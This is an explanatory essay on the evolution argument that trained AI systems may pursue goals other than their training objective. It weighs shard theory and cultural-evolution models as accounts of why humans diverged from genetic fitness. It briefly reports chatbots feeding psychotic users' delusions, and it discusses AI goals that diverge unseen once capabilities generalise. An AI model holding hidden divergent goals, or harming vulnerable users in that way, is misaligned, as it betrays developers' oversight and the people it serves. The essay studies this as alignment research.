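# Culture as a third optimizer in the evolution argument about AI goals

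## What is the evolution argument about AI goals, and where does culture enter it?

The evolution argument is a standard argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. It compares training an AI system to human evolution. Natural selection shaped humans for reproductive success, yet humans spend much of their lives on other things, some of which leave them with fewer children. Developers who train an AI system towards one objective may likewise end up with a system that pursues another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, gave the argument its best-known form, and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies heavily on it.

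In this form the argument involves two processes: natural selection, and the learning brain that natural selection produced. But people also pick up beliefs, skills and values from each other, and a value can spread this way even if it doesn't help anyone have children. This may explain most of the gap between what people want and what selection favoured. If so, the comparison with AI should focus less on the procedure that adjusts a model's internals and more on the values in the text the model learns from, some of which other models may have written. Unlike the original argument, the cultural version seems to have no standard texts, and its parts come from biologists, anthropologists and AI researchers who were mostly working on other questions.

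### Fitness and optimizers

Inclusive fitness is the success of an organism's genes in later generations, counting the copies that relatives pass on with its help. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of her aunt's. So a woman who saves two nieces' lives adds as much to her inclusive fitness as a woman who has one more child. Yudkowsky and Soares usually write "inclusive genetic fitness", but the extra word doesn't affect their argument.

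An optimizer here is any process, intended or not, that searches among alternatives and keeps those that score higher on some criterion. *Biological Evolution*, a university textbook chapter by Geib and Sefczek, lists the requirements for evolution as descent, variation and natural selection, none of which involves a plan. Brains also search, as when a person compares several routes home and takes the quickest. When one search process produces a second, the first is the outer optimizer and the second the inner optimizer, and the two may follow different criteria.

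In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky considers what a person would be like whose own criterion was fitness. He argues that such a person would never invent condoms or cookies, but would still eat, even without a separate drive to do so, because they would know that starved organisms leave no offspring.

### The argument in four steps

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, and over the long run it favoured nothing else.
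2. It produced brains that pursue food, sex, status and a great deal besides, with no general concern for fitness among their aims.
3. In the conditions where those brains evolved, these pursuits led to surviving descendants. In new conditions they often do not. Contraception is the standard case: it leaves the desire for sex intact and removes the children.
4. Therefore training a system on an objective need not produce a system that pursues that objective, even if the system does well on it throughout training.

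The least contentious part of the argument is that brains come with tastes but without a concern for fitness. Newborns reject bitter things and take to sugar without being taught. An article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens explains that bitter receptors detect toxins, and that selection fixes a response to a sensation as an instinct when the response is consistently beneficial across generations. But in the case of sugar, selection fixed a liking for the taste. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) notes that people, who now control their food supply, manufacture sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy.

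Yudkowsky stated the argument briefly in 2022, as item 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness," he writes, although selection applied a very exact, very simple criterion to their ancestors. He adds that this is the only known case, and that he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again.

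Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, published the same year, added a claim about timing. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about fitness even if they had tried. Their human descendants did not switch to pursuing fitness when they became able to reason about it. They invented condoms, and they will "fight you if you try to remove their enjoyment of good food". Soares expects AI systems to go through something similar, which he calls a "sharp left turn", when at some point a system's abilities start to carry over into domains far from its training but its good behaviour does not.

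The 2025 book devotes a chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", to the argument. The examples are more everyday than in 2022. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book by Kraus (2025), mentions ice cream and Doritos, which people crave although evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce. In the book's online supplement, on a page headed *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to...?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have acquired a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to quite different behaviour once the AI had other options.

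The same page asks why people do not queue at sperm and egg banks as eagerly as they try to get into Ivy League universities, and it reports an informal online poll. A "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to arrange that a million children born next year will each carry one of your chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 49 per cent declined. At a price of $10,000, only 30 per cent said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child receives only 23 from each parent, so the true equivalent is nearer 43,500, which makes the refusals more surprising. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an odd sample and some of them may simply have distrusted the superbeing. The poll is fair evidence that many people have no straightforward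 wish to spread their genes, but a poll of this kind cannot establish why.

### How developers train an AI system

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a lesson from a mathematics teaching site, uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 brightness values go in, and a guess at the digit comes out. A loss function measures how wrong the guesses are. Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces this error by adjusting the parameters again and again, each time by the rule

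θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small step size. The minus sign means that every step goes downhill. ml4a's *How neural networks are trained* compares this to a descent from a mountain in many short stretches, with the risk of getting stuck in a trough on the way.

Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, the training corpus. Post-training then pushes it towards behaviour that the developers want. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Soares for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), describes the usual methods. People write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second algorithm learns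 to predict which answer people will prefer. Its predictions then guide further training. Soares adds that developers of current reasoning models have the model produce long chains of reasoning on mathematical problems and reinforce those that reach a correct solution.

In the analogy, gradient descent takes the place of natural selection as the outer optimizer. The trained network is the inner optimizer if it plans and weighs options itself. Soares grants that natural selection and gradient descent differ, and claims only that both are forms of hill climbing, in which each makes small changes and keeps what scores better.

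Soares also uses the human case to explain why a helpful chatbot does not reassure him. An observer of early humans might have two theories: that humans care about reproduction, or that they care about various things that happen to lead to reproduction and will invent birth control when they can. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more surviving children, so observing this doesn't show which is right. Soares argues that a chatbot's good behavior under conditions like those of its training likewise doesn't show what it cares about. Finding out requires looking at unusual cases, and he points to chatbots that have fed the delusions of psychotic users while stating, when asked, that nobody should do this.

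### How much one case can prove

The four steps conclude only with a "need not" claim, so one example is enough to establish it, and humans are one. Even people who dislike the analogy can accept that conclusion. One contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls evolution a perfectly fine example of the general lesson that a model trained on a reward may have no goal of maximising it, and says that other examples would also work.

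Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, that divergence is the normal result. They argue that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions. But a goal that matches the training objective in every case that comes up during training, and departs from it elsewhere, causes no errors for training to correct. Training therefore shapes a system's abilities in a way that it doesn't shape its goals. MIRI's list includes this idea as the principle that capabilities generalize further than alignment, where alignment is the match between a system's goals and the ones its developers meant it to have.

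The theory may be right, but humans are the only observed case that supports it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical reply to the book, describes the analogy with natural selection as the book's main argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail. A forecast from a single case depends on an accurate account of what happened in that case. The precedent is weak if human goals diverged from genetic fitness because of something that AI training lacks. If AI training has a counterpart to that cause, the counterpart is the place to look for trouble. Kraus raises one possible difference, that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes, and culture is another.

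### Three processes that shape a person

Yudkowsky brings in culture in item 15, just before the famous item 16, as part of a rough chronology of how humans diverged from reproductive fitness. He writes that humans stayed more or less aligned with fitness even after farming arrived, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. They diverged late and quickly, during a burst of technology that included contraception. People also began to reflect on themselves far more and "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution". He doesn't estimate how much each of these contributed. Soares also mentions culture, but in connection with human abilities rather than human goals. Some people tell him that the invention of culture explains how humans outstripped other animals, and he declines to argue the point.

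Cultural transmission is the process by which people acquire beliefs, skills and values from others through imitation, teaching or language. When people could acquire any of several alternatives, such as different views on the right age to marry, each alternative is called a cultural variant. Some variants spread to more people than others, and the resulting change in what a population believes and values is called cultural evolution. It differs from within-lifetime learning, in which one person's brain changes through that person's own experience of reward and failed predictions.

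Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in a species without culture, whatever an animal has learned dies with it, and only changes in the genome carry information to the next generation. Humans also use culture to pass on what they learn.

| Process | What varies | What persists | Where the information sits | Length of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Versions of genes in different individuals | Versions whose carriers, and carriers' kin, leave more descendants | DNA | One generation, 20 years or more |
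| Within-lifetime learning | Actions, expectations and habits of thought in one person | Those that brought reward or predicted events well | Connections between the neurons of one brain | Less than a second to some days |
| Cultural evolution | Cultural variants in a population | Variants that more people copy, teach or remember | Many brains, and also writing and made objects | From one conversation to one generation |

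Natural selection shapes a person's values only indirectly. It acts on genes, which build the brain's reward circuitry, and that circuitry drives learning by marking experiences as good or bad. Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly, so it looks more like learning than like selection. This resemblance matters a great deal to proponents of shard theory, who hold that values grow out of whatever reward has reinforced.

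The stock examples also depend on the three processes to different degrees, although the usual presentations don't distinguish them. A craving for Doritos requires an inborn taste and a food industry, but nobody has to learn from others to enjoy eating them. No gene specifies a desire for an Ivy League degree. A young person may want one because the people around her prize it, or because good marks have brought her praise since she was six, and it is hard to tell these apart from the outside. Contraception is an even harder case, because it explains how a couple can have sex without having eight children, but not why they wanted only two.

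Some writers see no divergence from fitness to explain, because a species of more than eight billion has reproduced successfully. Others accept that people diverge from fitness but disagree about the cause. In the learning explanation, reward-driven learning during each lifetime forms values other than fitness. The cultural explanation attributes the divergence mainly to values spreading from person to person by routes that don't depend on having children.

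## Can learning within one lifetime explain why people diverge from fitness?

Shard theory is the fullest statement of the learning explanation. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, set it out in a series of forum posts in 2022. They wanted to know how a brain that starts with a few simple rewards, such as sweetness, comes to care about friends, dogs or justice.

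### How a reward turns into a value

Pope and Turner assume that genes don't specify the details of most brain circuits. The circuits start out more or less random and learn from experience, partly by predicting what comes next and partly through reward. Genes do supply some crude reward circuitry. One circuit might respond to sugar, and Pope and Turner suggest that another might respond to smiles.

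CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary, uses the example of a friend who smiles. Suppose a six-year-old, Maya, goes over to another child, Leo, and tells him a joke. Leo smiles, which triggers Maya's reward circuitry. Her brain then has to identify which of its recent activity led to the reward, a step called credit assignment. It strengthens the thoughts that seem responsible, such as deciding to go over to Leo and thinking of telling a joke. Those thoughts come more readily the next time Leo is nearby. After enough repetitions, just seeing Leo makes Maya want to play with him.

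Pope and Turner call a learned influence of this kind a shard, and Maya now has a friendship shard. Its effect depends on context, so it may not influence her at her grandmother's house. Similarly, Turner reports that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them.

Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes how a simpler shard grows. A baby that once got a lollipop into its mouth by reaching for a bright red disc will reach for red discs again. If it cries and someone brings the lollipop within reach, credit assignment strengthens the crying as well as the reaching, and each success makes the next more likely. Pope and Turner use bidding as an analogy for what happens when several shards are active at once. A thirsty Maya who sees both Leo and a carton of juice will tend towards the plan that past rewards have strengthened more, or towards a plan that gets her both.

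"Values" here means whatever moves a person to act, which philosophers usually call desires. Someone who believes in charity but never gives does not value charity in this sense. In Turner's view, past rewards form a shard, but the shard is not a forecast of reward and can keep influencing decisions after the reward has gone. Pope imagines a button that would drive a person's reward circuitry to its maximum but kill someone in their family. Most people would refuse to press it, because they learned to love their relatives through many small rewards and that love now outweighs a much larger one. So people diverge from their own reward circuitry as well as from fitness. Pope says he isn't claiming that it is easy to give a learner the right goals.

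The theory is hard to test, because people with different histories of reward could end up with almost any values. Turner suggests testing its assumptions instead. If brains turned out not to learn from reward, the theory would fail. Some behaviour counts against a version in which reward learning explains all behaviour. Rats that are short of salt become drawn to cues for extremely salty water, and hormonal changes in pregnancy prepare a first-time mother to groom her young as soon as they are born. It's also unclear whether the mechanism explains more than simple wants. One commenter on *shard theory is it true for humans*, a later forum post, accepts it for very basic learning systems but wonders whether larger ones develop higher-level goals.

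### Pope's case against the evolution analogy

In a separate essay in 2022, Pope used this picture of learning against the evolution argument. Selection, he argues, worked on the learning process and the reward circuitry, and these produced people's values in whatever surroundings they grew up in. Given all three, a person's evolutionary history adds nothing to a prediction of what that person will value. Statisticians call this screening off, and it can be written as

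P(V | L, R, E, H) = P(V | L, R, E)

where V stands for the person's values, L for the learning process, R for the reward circuitry, E for the environment and H for the evolutionary history. The bar means "given".

If H drops out, the useful comparison for AI is between one learner and another. Besides the likeness between gradient descent and learning, Pope points out that a genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a modern neural network. There are also billions of people to study, each with somewhat different circuitry and experiences, but only one human species. Psychologists can watch people learn today and run experiments on them, while biologists remain unsure which pressures acted on early humans. Pope concedes that human minds are a small sample of possible minds, but replies that human evolution, which happened once, is an even smaller one.

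He estimated that about 60 per cent of the evidence on how a learner's values relate to its training criterion should come from human learning, about 4 per cent from human evolution, and about 36 per cent from everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and experiments on AI systems. He therefore gave human learning about fifteen times as much weight as evolution. This was one researcher's opinion at one time, and he described the estimate as not very deeply considered. In a later note, he wrote that he had shifted his weights quite a lot towards current results on AI systems after learning more about the theory of deep learning.

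Pope also argues that selection could not have made people value inclusive fitness. Selection can only favour a trait that varies, and no ancestral human had the concept, so none of them cared about it more than the others did. Turner reaches the same conclusion from shard theory. Reward strengthens thoughts that a person has just had, so it can't strengthen a thought that nobody has. Early humans couldn't have learned the concept from their senses either, since nothing they saw or heard revealed that DNA exists. A genome that made them care about DNA would have had to encode a model of it. Food and pain need much less specification, because every child experiences them.

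Soares starts from nearly the same premise, that apes could not have reasoned about fitness. He is struck that humans did not switch to pursuing it once they could reason about it. Shard theory offers a reason for this. By the time a student hears about inclusive fitness in a biology lecture, she has had twenty years of rewards for caring about other things, and the lecture does not make her want more descendants.

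Ancestral humans' lack of a concept of fitness can explain why people don't want fitness as such, but not why a couple who like children stop at two. Ancestral parents could count their children, and presumably some wanted more than others did. Selection could have strengthened a desire for many healthy children without anyone understanding inheritance.

In 2023 Pope added the objection that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, in which the same kind of learner starts afresh on different data. The analogy usually treats them as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in a world of condoms and ice cream, where its behaviour stopped serving fitness. On that view, humans look like an example of what AI researchers worry about, a system that behaves well in training and badly in use. Pope points out that nobody who buys condoms today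 grew up in the ancestral environment, and that brains learn throughout life from whatever surrounds them. Two separate runs will naturally produce different behaviour, so the difference is poor evidence about what a single trained system will do when its inputs change.

This seems right about brains, but the genome did go through something like training and deployment. Selection adapted the sense of taste to a world where sweet things contained energy, and the same inborn liking for sweetness now makes people enjoy sucralose. The usual account therefore still works for inborn tastes, but it works badly for anything people have to learn, such as a desire for an Ivy League degree.

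### Same reward circuitry, different teachers

The two training runs differ in their data, and much of a child's data comes from other people. The E in the formula includes climate and diet, but also everything that parents, teachers and friends say, praise and do. Pope's argument doesn't require him to separate these influences. To measure culture's effect, one has to split E into the physical surroundings and the teaching, then change only the teaching.

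Two hypothetical identical twins, Ana and Beth, grow up in different adoptive families with the same income, food and climate. Ana's relatives crowd round every new baby, and they smile most warmly at Ana when she looks after her cousins. The adults in Beth's family talk about their careers, and they smile most warmly at Beth when she brings home a good school report. At thirty, Ana wants five children, while Beth wants one, after she makes partner at her law firm.

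Shard theory can account for both women. In each, circuitry that responds to smiles has strengthened the thoughts that came before the smiles. But this circuitry is the same in both women, so it can't explain why they differ. The difference comes from the adults around them, who probably learned much of what they care about from other people.

Screening off doesn't show that culture matters less than learning. Given a complete record of Beth's upbringing, the history of her community's ideas about careers adds nothing to a prediction of what she will want. The same is true of her evolutionary history, yet both are causes of her values. Similarly, a doctor who finds cholera bacteria in a patient can predict the course of the illness without knowing about the contaminated well, but would need to know about it to explain why the whole street is ill.

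The learning and cultural explanations therefore overlap a good deal, though Pope doesn't draw this conclusion himself. Reward learning may be how a value takes hold in one person, while culture determines which values are available to learn. The two explanations differ on how far people would diverge from fitness if all their rewards came from the physical world and none from each other. Shard theory doesn't settle this, and testing it would require raising children without other people, which would be unethical.

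The example also weakens Pope's point about numbers. Billions of people are billions of separate pieces of evidence only if each formed values independently. If many copied their values from the same sources, the effective number is much smaller.

### Miller's objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that shard theory gives genes too little to do. He regards it as a relatively "blank slate" theory, in which people inherit a few simple rewards and learn everything else. Against it he cites research on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for:

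h² = V_G / V_P

where V_P is the variance of a trait in the population and V_G is the part of that variance due to genes. A value of 0 means that genetic differences explain none of the variation, and a value of 1 means that they explain all of it. Miller cites a 2015 analysis that pooled twin studies of 17,804 traits, with more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values come out at about 40 per cent. Researchers have also found that religiosity, vegetarianism and the qualities people look for in a partner are partly heritable. Growing up in the same household typically made very little difference.

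Miller also disputes Pope's reasoning for the theory, which is that genes can't directly attach fear to the idea of death, because each brain forms that idea for itself and stores it in no predictable place. Miller answers that genes never had to find a finished spine or retina to build one, because selection kept the variants that built better ones. He says Pope's reasoning would also rule out the evolution of complex organs.

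The shard theorists replied that their claim was about how genes influence values, and that the influence might be large. They guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variance in a given trait, including values. Reward circuitry can differ between people, and even simple circuitry can lead to complex values. They cited domesticated foxes as evidence, since breeders could hardly have selected for tameness if all the foxes had the same inborn rewards. They insist on a narrower restriction than Miller supposed, which is that a circuit fixed in advance by genes can't easily pick out an idea the brain hasn't learned yet.

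Miller also objected that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise as people grow up, whereas shard theory, as he read it, predicts a fall because experience accumulates. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, finds the rise unsurprising. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child she never encounters such ideas, so she can't adopt them. By adulthood she has met more people, read more books and had time to find the views that suit her. Alice's genes affect which ideas attract her, but she still depends on other people to supply them.

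The shard theorists have the stronger argument here, since high heritability is compatible with learning as the mechanism. It is also compatible with a large role for culture. Height is strongly heritable, yet in many countries people are taller than their great-grandparents because better food raised the average for nearly everyone. Similarly, if couples throughout a country came to want two children instead of six, the heritability of desired family size could stay the same. The weak effect of shared households is harder to reconcile with a cultural explanation, at least one in which parents do most of the teaching. But twins in one country usually share a language, a school system and much of their entertainment, even if they grow up in different homes. An influence that affects everyone equally adds nothing to the variance, so a twin study can't detect it.

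### Culture that works through reward

Recent work on cultural evolution connects the two explanations more closely. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, ask how culture changes what people want for its own sake. They separate this from knowledge of how to get it. In their model a person weighs up an action by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding the results:

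value of action a = Σ p(outcome | a) × R(outcome)

Suppose a child believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. If chocolate has a value of 10 for her and finding nothing has a value of 0, opening the fridge has an expected value of 9. Her brother changes the probabilities, but not her values, if he tells her that the chocolate is in the cupboard. Her values, R, change if her friends put her off chocolate altogether.

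Rigoli and Lennon describe two ways something neutral can become desirable in itself. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which it repeatedly appears with something already rewarding. They cite an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before they received sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made it a sign of sickness. Afterwards the rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue, even though no sugar water was on offer, so the cue itself had become desirable. Children can acquire such a preference by watching others. In another experiment, children who had only watched other children see a cue and then get a reward later worked to see the cue themselves.

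The other route, imitative incentive learning, does not require such pairing. Greer and Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs during a task, but couldn't see what the others were doing. When they were next given a task with discs as the reward, their performance improved. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children thought the others wanted the discs, and came to want them too.

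This is the closest evidence here to showing a value pass from one person to another without any reward to the learner beyond the thing itself, but wanting discs is very different from religion or family size. Greer and Singer-Dudek's title describes the effect as conditioned reinforcement, so treating it as a separate category is partly a matter of interpretation. The children may also have wanted the discs in order to be like the others. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about a person who copies a celebrity's haircut, who may have come to like the haircut or may just hope to be admired for it. They say researchers don't yet know when imitation produces a new want in its own right.

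They apply both routes to whole societies. A medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake, and folk tales could teach the same lesson to serfs who had escaped punishment. The rewards change when society changes. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, surviving peasants could bargain harder with their landlords, and some historians think this led them to want freedom and autonomy. Imitation usually slows such changes in values, because most people available to copy still hold the old ones. It can even preserve a ritual or taboo that no longer brings any reward.

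Rigoli and Lennon expect this arrangement to be broadly adaptive because learned values follow inborn rewards, natural selection attached those rewards to things that helped people survive and reproduce, and imitation stops values from changing too quickly. If so, culture should keep people fairly close to fitness, and their divergence from it still needs an explanation. The divergence arises because inborn rewards don't always match fitness. A couple with contraception and a good income can have food, sex, company and status with one child or none. Learned values that serve their inborn rewards very well may therefore be bad for their fitness.

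Cadenas, writing in the philosophy of biology in 2023, gives approval the main role in passing on norms. Learning from consequences alone is dangerous and difficult. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom may not live to use the lesson, and a farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether to blame the seed, the soil or the weather. A scolding does little harm and comes at the moment of the mistake. The cultural evolution theorists Boyd and Richerson treated reward learning as a difficult and risky process that individuals go through alone. Cadenas argues that they therefore dismissed it too quickly as a means of passing on norms. A taste for approval may itself be learned. Babies discover that a contented parent brings food and warmth and that an angry one makes loud noises, and they come to value the contentment for its own sake. Cadenas offers this as an account of how norms could have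 spread, but formal models and experiments are still needed to show whether approval is strong enough.

Approval can also sustain a practice whose users misunderstand it. Kantu farmers in Kalimantan, on Borneo, consult the behaviour of birds to decide where to plant. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this helps by making their choices random, since farmers who trust their own judgement wrongly assume that a recently flooded field is safe from another flood. The farmers don't need to know this to keep consulting the birds. Their neighbours respect those who do and disapprove of those who try something else, and after a bad harvest a farmer can suspect that he performed the ritual wrongly.

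Cadenas recognizes that approval is a reliable guide only when the people giving it share the learner's interests. A father has no reason to teach his son bad farming. He also has a genetic interest in his son having children, although Cadenas doesn't make that argument. The son's schoolteacher and friends have no such interest, but he can learn what to want from their approval as readily as from his father's.

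## Why would learning from other people lead away from fitness?

Natural selection built the brain that lets a boy learn what to want from his schoolteacher, but it didn't make him more careful about whom he learns from. Boyd and Richerson explain why in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*. They argue that culture changes the course of human evolution, "but not because culture is learned".

Other animals learn too, and selection has shaped how they learn so that what they pick up usually serves their fitness. If so, learning alone can't explain why humans should diverge from fitness further than baboons do. Boyd and Richerson answer that learning from others brings a new trade-off. It gives people skills that nobody could invent alone, but only if they accept most of what they are taught, including some things that harm them.

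### Accuracy and generality

Boyd and Richerson call a way of learning accurate if it produces well-adapted behaviour in one environment, and general if it does so in many. Every learner needs some knowledge to start with, such as which cues to trust and how to respond to them. A fixed amount of this knowledge can cover a few environments in detail or many roughly. A general learner will therefore make more mistakes than a specialist in the specialist's environment.

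The inborn dislike of bitter things is a compromise of this kind. It guards against poisons, but some poisons aren't bitter, and bitter acorns become edible after cooking or soaking. People would make fewer mistakes with a tongue that could identify every harmful compound, but there are so many compounds that such a tongue would take more resources than it was worth.

Most animals inherit their starting knowledge in their genes. Boyd and Richerson imagine moving a group of baboons from the wetlands of the Okavango Delta to the desert of western Namibia. They expect the newcomers would soon behave much like the local baboons, even without meeting any, because a baboon is born with most of what it needs to know. The same animals could never learn to live on Arctic tundra. People have lived both on the tundra and in the Kalahari, and they learned from each other what they weren't born knowing.

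Their main example is the kayak. Arctic hunters needed a fast boat to get close to seals, and their kayaks sometimes weighed less than 15 kilograms and could sustain 7 knots. A builder has to choose the shape of the frame, how its parts join, and the species, sex and season of the skins. Ten such decisions with three options each would give 59,049 possible designs. A young Aleut can try one or two changes and watch how other people's boats perform, but he sees few boats and the sea is different every day, so he will do better to copy his father and cousins closely. People did this for at least 80 generations, and occasional small improvements that others copied added up to a boat that no individual could have designed.

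Marriage customs are harder to judge than kayaks, since a badly made kayak leaks. Tibetan women often have two or three husbands, and a woman can't try each number for a lifetime to find out which is best. She also can't easily tell from her neighbours' lives how to divide her time between work and family. Boyd and Richerson argue that when the best cultural variant is this hard to identify, selection favours people who rely heavily on imitation and little on their own experience.

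### The price of credulity

"Gullibility may be an adaptation, because critical thinking is costly", write McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*. They support this with a model that has two kinds of people. Individual learners pay a cost C to experiment, and always find the one behaviour that currently works, which is worth B. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random adult from the previous generation. In each generation there is a probability u that the environment changes and makes all existing behaviour useless. If a is the proportion of adults whose behaviour works, then

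fitness of an individual learner = B − C

fitness of a copier = B × a

Copying pays well while copiers are rare, because most of the adults they imitate have worked things out for themselves. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy other copiers, outdated behaviour stays in circulation for longer, and a falls. Selection stops changing the mix when both kinds do equally well. The share of individual learners is then

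L = (B/C − 1) / (1/u − 1)

Suppose B is 10, C is 5 and u is 0.1. Then L is one ninth, so about 89 per cent of people copy without checking. On average, half of the adults they copy from are doing something useless. Selection produced this population and doesn't favour people who check more.

Copiers and individual learners both end up with a fitness of 5, the same as if nobody copied. The model can therefore explain why credulity persists, but not how culture made humans so successful. It leaves out the accumulated improvements that Boyd and Richerson use to explain that success, such as the 80 generations of work behind a kayak that an Aleut copies.

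Some direct evidence suggests that people don't check very carefully before adopting others' opinions. The economist Robin Hanson's post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes an experiment from Richerson and Boyd's book *Not by Genes Alone*, in which people gave their opinions on student activism. Some had first heard the opinion of an expert on student activism, and others that of an expert on the Ming dynasty. The two groups were equally likely to adopt their expert's opinion. The participants had little to lose by being wrong, so the result may not carry over to decisions about marriage or children.

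Credulity alone would lead some couples to have too many children for their fitness and others too few. For a whole population to move towards smaller families, something has to favour the cultural variants that reduce fitness. Boyd and Richerson argue that when people adopt values from others with little change, those values are inherited, though not through genes. The values that attract the most learners then become more common, and these may not be the ones that lead to the most children.

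### When can a costly value spread?

Parental transmission is learning a cultural variant from one's parents, and non-parental transmission is learning it from anyone else. A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a few people acquire a new value, such as devotion to a career, that reduces their number of children by a fraction s and raises their influence on other people's children by a fraction b. Let v be the share of learning that comes from parents.

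In a population of constant size, an average adult passes on their values to one learner in the next generation. A fraction v of that comes through the adult's own children and 1 − v through other people's. Someone with the new value has only (1 − s) times as many children, but (1 + b) times as much influence elsewhere. Each generation therefore multiplies the number of carriers by

v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 + b) = 1 + (1 − v)b − vs

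The value spreads if this growth factor is above 1, which requires

(1 − v)b > vs

It must gain more through other people's children than it loses through its carriers' own children. The table uses s = 0.4, for example when a couple has three children instead of five.

| Share of learning from parents (v) | Extra influence needed (b) | Growth factor if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No amount is enough | 0.60 |
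| 0.8 | More than 1.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | More than 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | More than 0.1 | 1.32 |

If children learn only from their parents, the value can never spread, however much others admire the people who hold it. But if children learn only a fifth of their values from their parents, the value can spread when its holders are just over 10 per cent more influential than other people, even if they have two-fifths fewer children.

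These growth factors apply only while the new value is rare. As it spreads, people without it have more children than the average, which helps the old value survive. If b = 0.5, the new value stops spreading once a quarter of the population holds it when v = 0.5, but spreads to everyone when v = 0.2.

Even with non-parental transmission, if there is no extra influence (b = 0), the growth factor is 1 − vs and the value slowly disappears. The cultural explanation therefore needs a reason why people with fewer children would have more influence. Collins's *Maladaptive ideas* quotes Boyd and Richerson's example of educated professionals. Training for a profession takes years that might otherwise go to raising children. But professionals have high status, so beliefs that help someone become one can spread even if they limit reproduction.

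A value can spread even if its carriers have no children. With s = 1, the condition becomes b > v/(1 − v), so a celibate teacher needs over 25 per cent more influence than other adults if v is 0.2, and over twice their influence if v is 0.5. Boyd and Richerson suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible real case. They also mention the Shakers, a celibate American sect that failed to recruit enough followers.

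Neither v nor b is easy to measure. Richerson and Boyd say, in another passage Hanson quotes, that several independent studies found that transmission within the family was unimportant. This agrees with the twin studies Miller cites, in which sharing a household made little difference. But some anthropologists think parents matter a great deal for certain kinds of knowledge, and v is probably much lower for slang than for religion.

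As for b, McElreath and Henrich use the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa to show how strongly people respond to success. The new seed yielded about 20 per cent more than the old, and nearly all farmers adopted it between 1928 and 1941. In a simple model where farmers compare results and tend to copy whoever does better, adoption is much slower with a 20 per cent advantage, and matches the 13 years only if the advantage is about 50 per cent. Farmers apparently exaggerated the difference when they decided whom to copy. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that farmers copy once a year and never work anything out alone, but it suggests that a modest difference in success can produce a large difference in influence.

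### The published models

*A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) treats the problem as a game between genes and culture. Each has its own fitness, meaning how well it gets passed on, and both affect the same behaviour. Usually no single behaviour is best for both. Selection changes each until neither could do better unless the other changed, a state called a Nash equilibrium. The resulting behaviour is often a compromise that is best for neither.

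Two chromosomes in the same body have no such conflict, because they have the same chance of reaching each child, so whatever helps one spread helps the other. The case v = 1 is similar, since a value that passes only from parent to child spreads only if its carriers have children. Boyd and Richerson list several ways culture departs from this pattern. People can pass it on to strangers, mothers and fathers need not contribute equally, and teaching continues long after conception, so people past childbearing age matter more than they do in genetic inheritance.

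The 1976 models also limit how far culture can reduce genetic fitness. Particular customs and values can be harmful, but the benefits of the capacity for culture must outweigh its harms overall, at least once genetic evolution has had time to respond, or selection would remove it.

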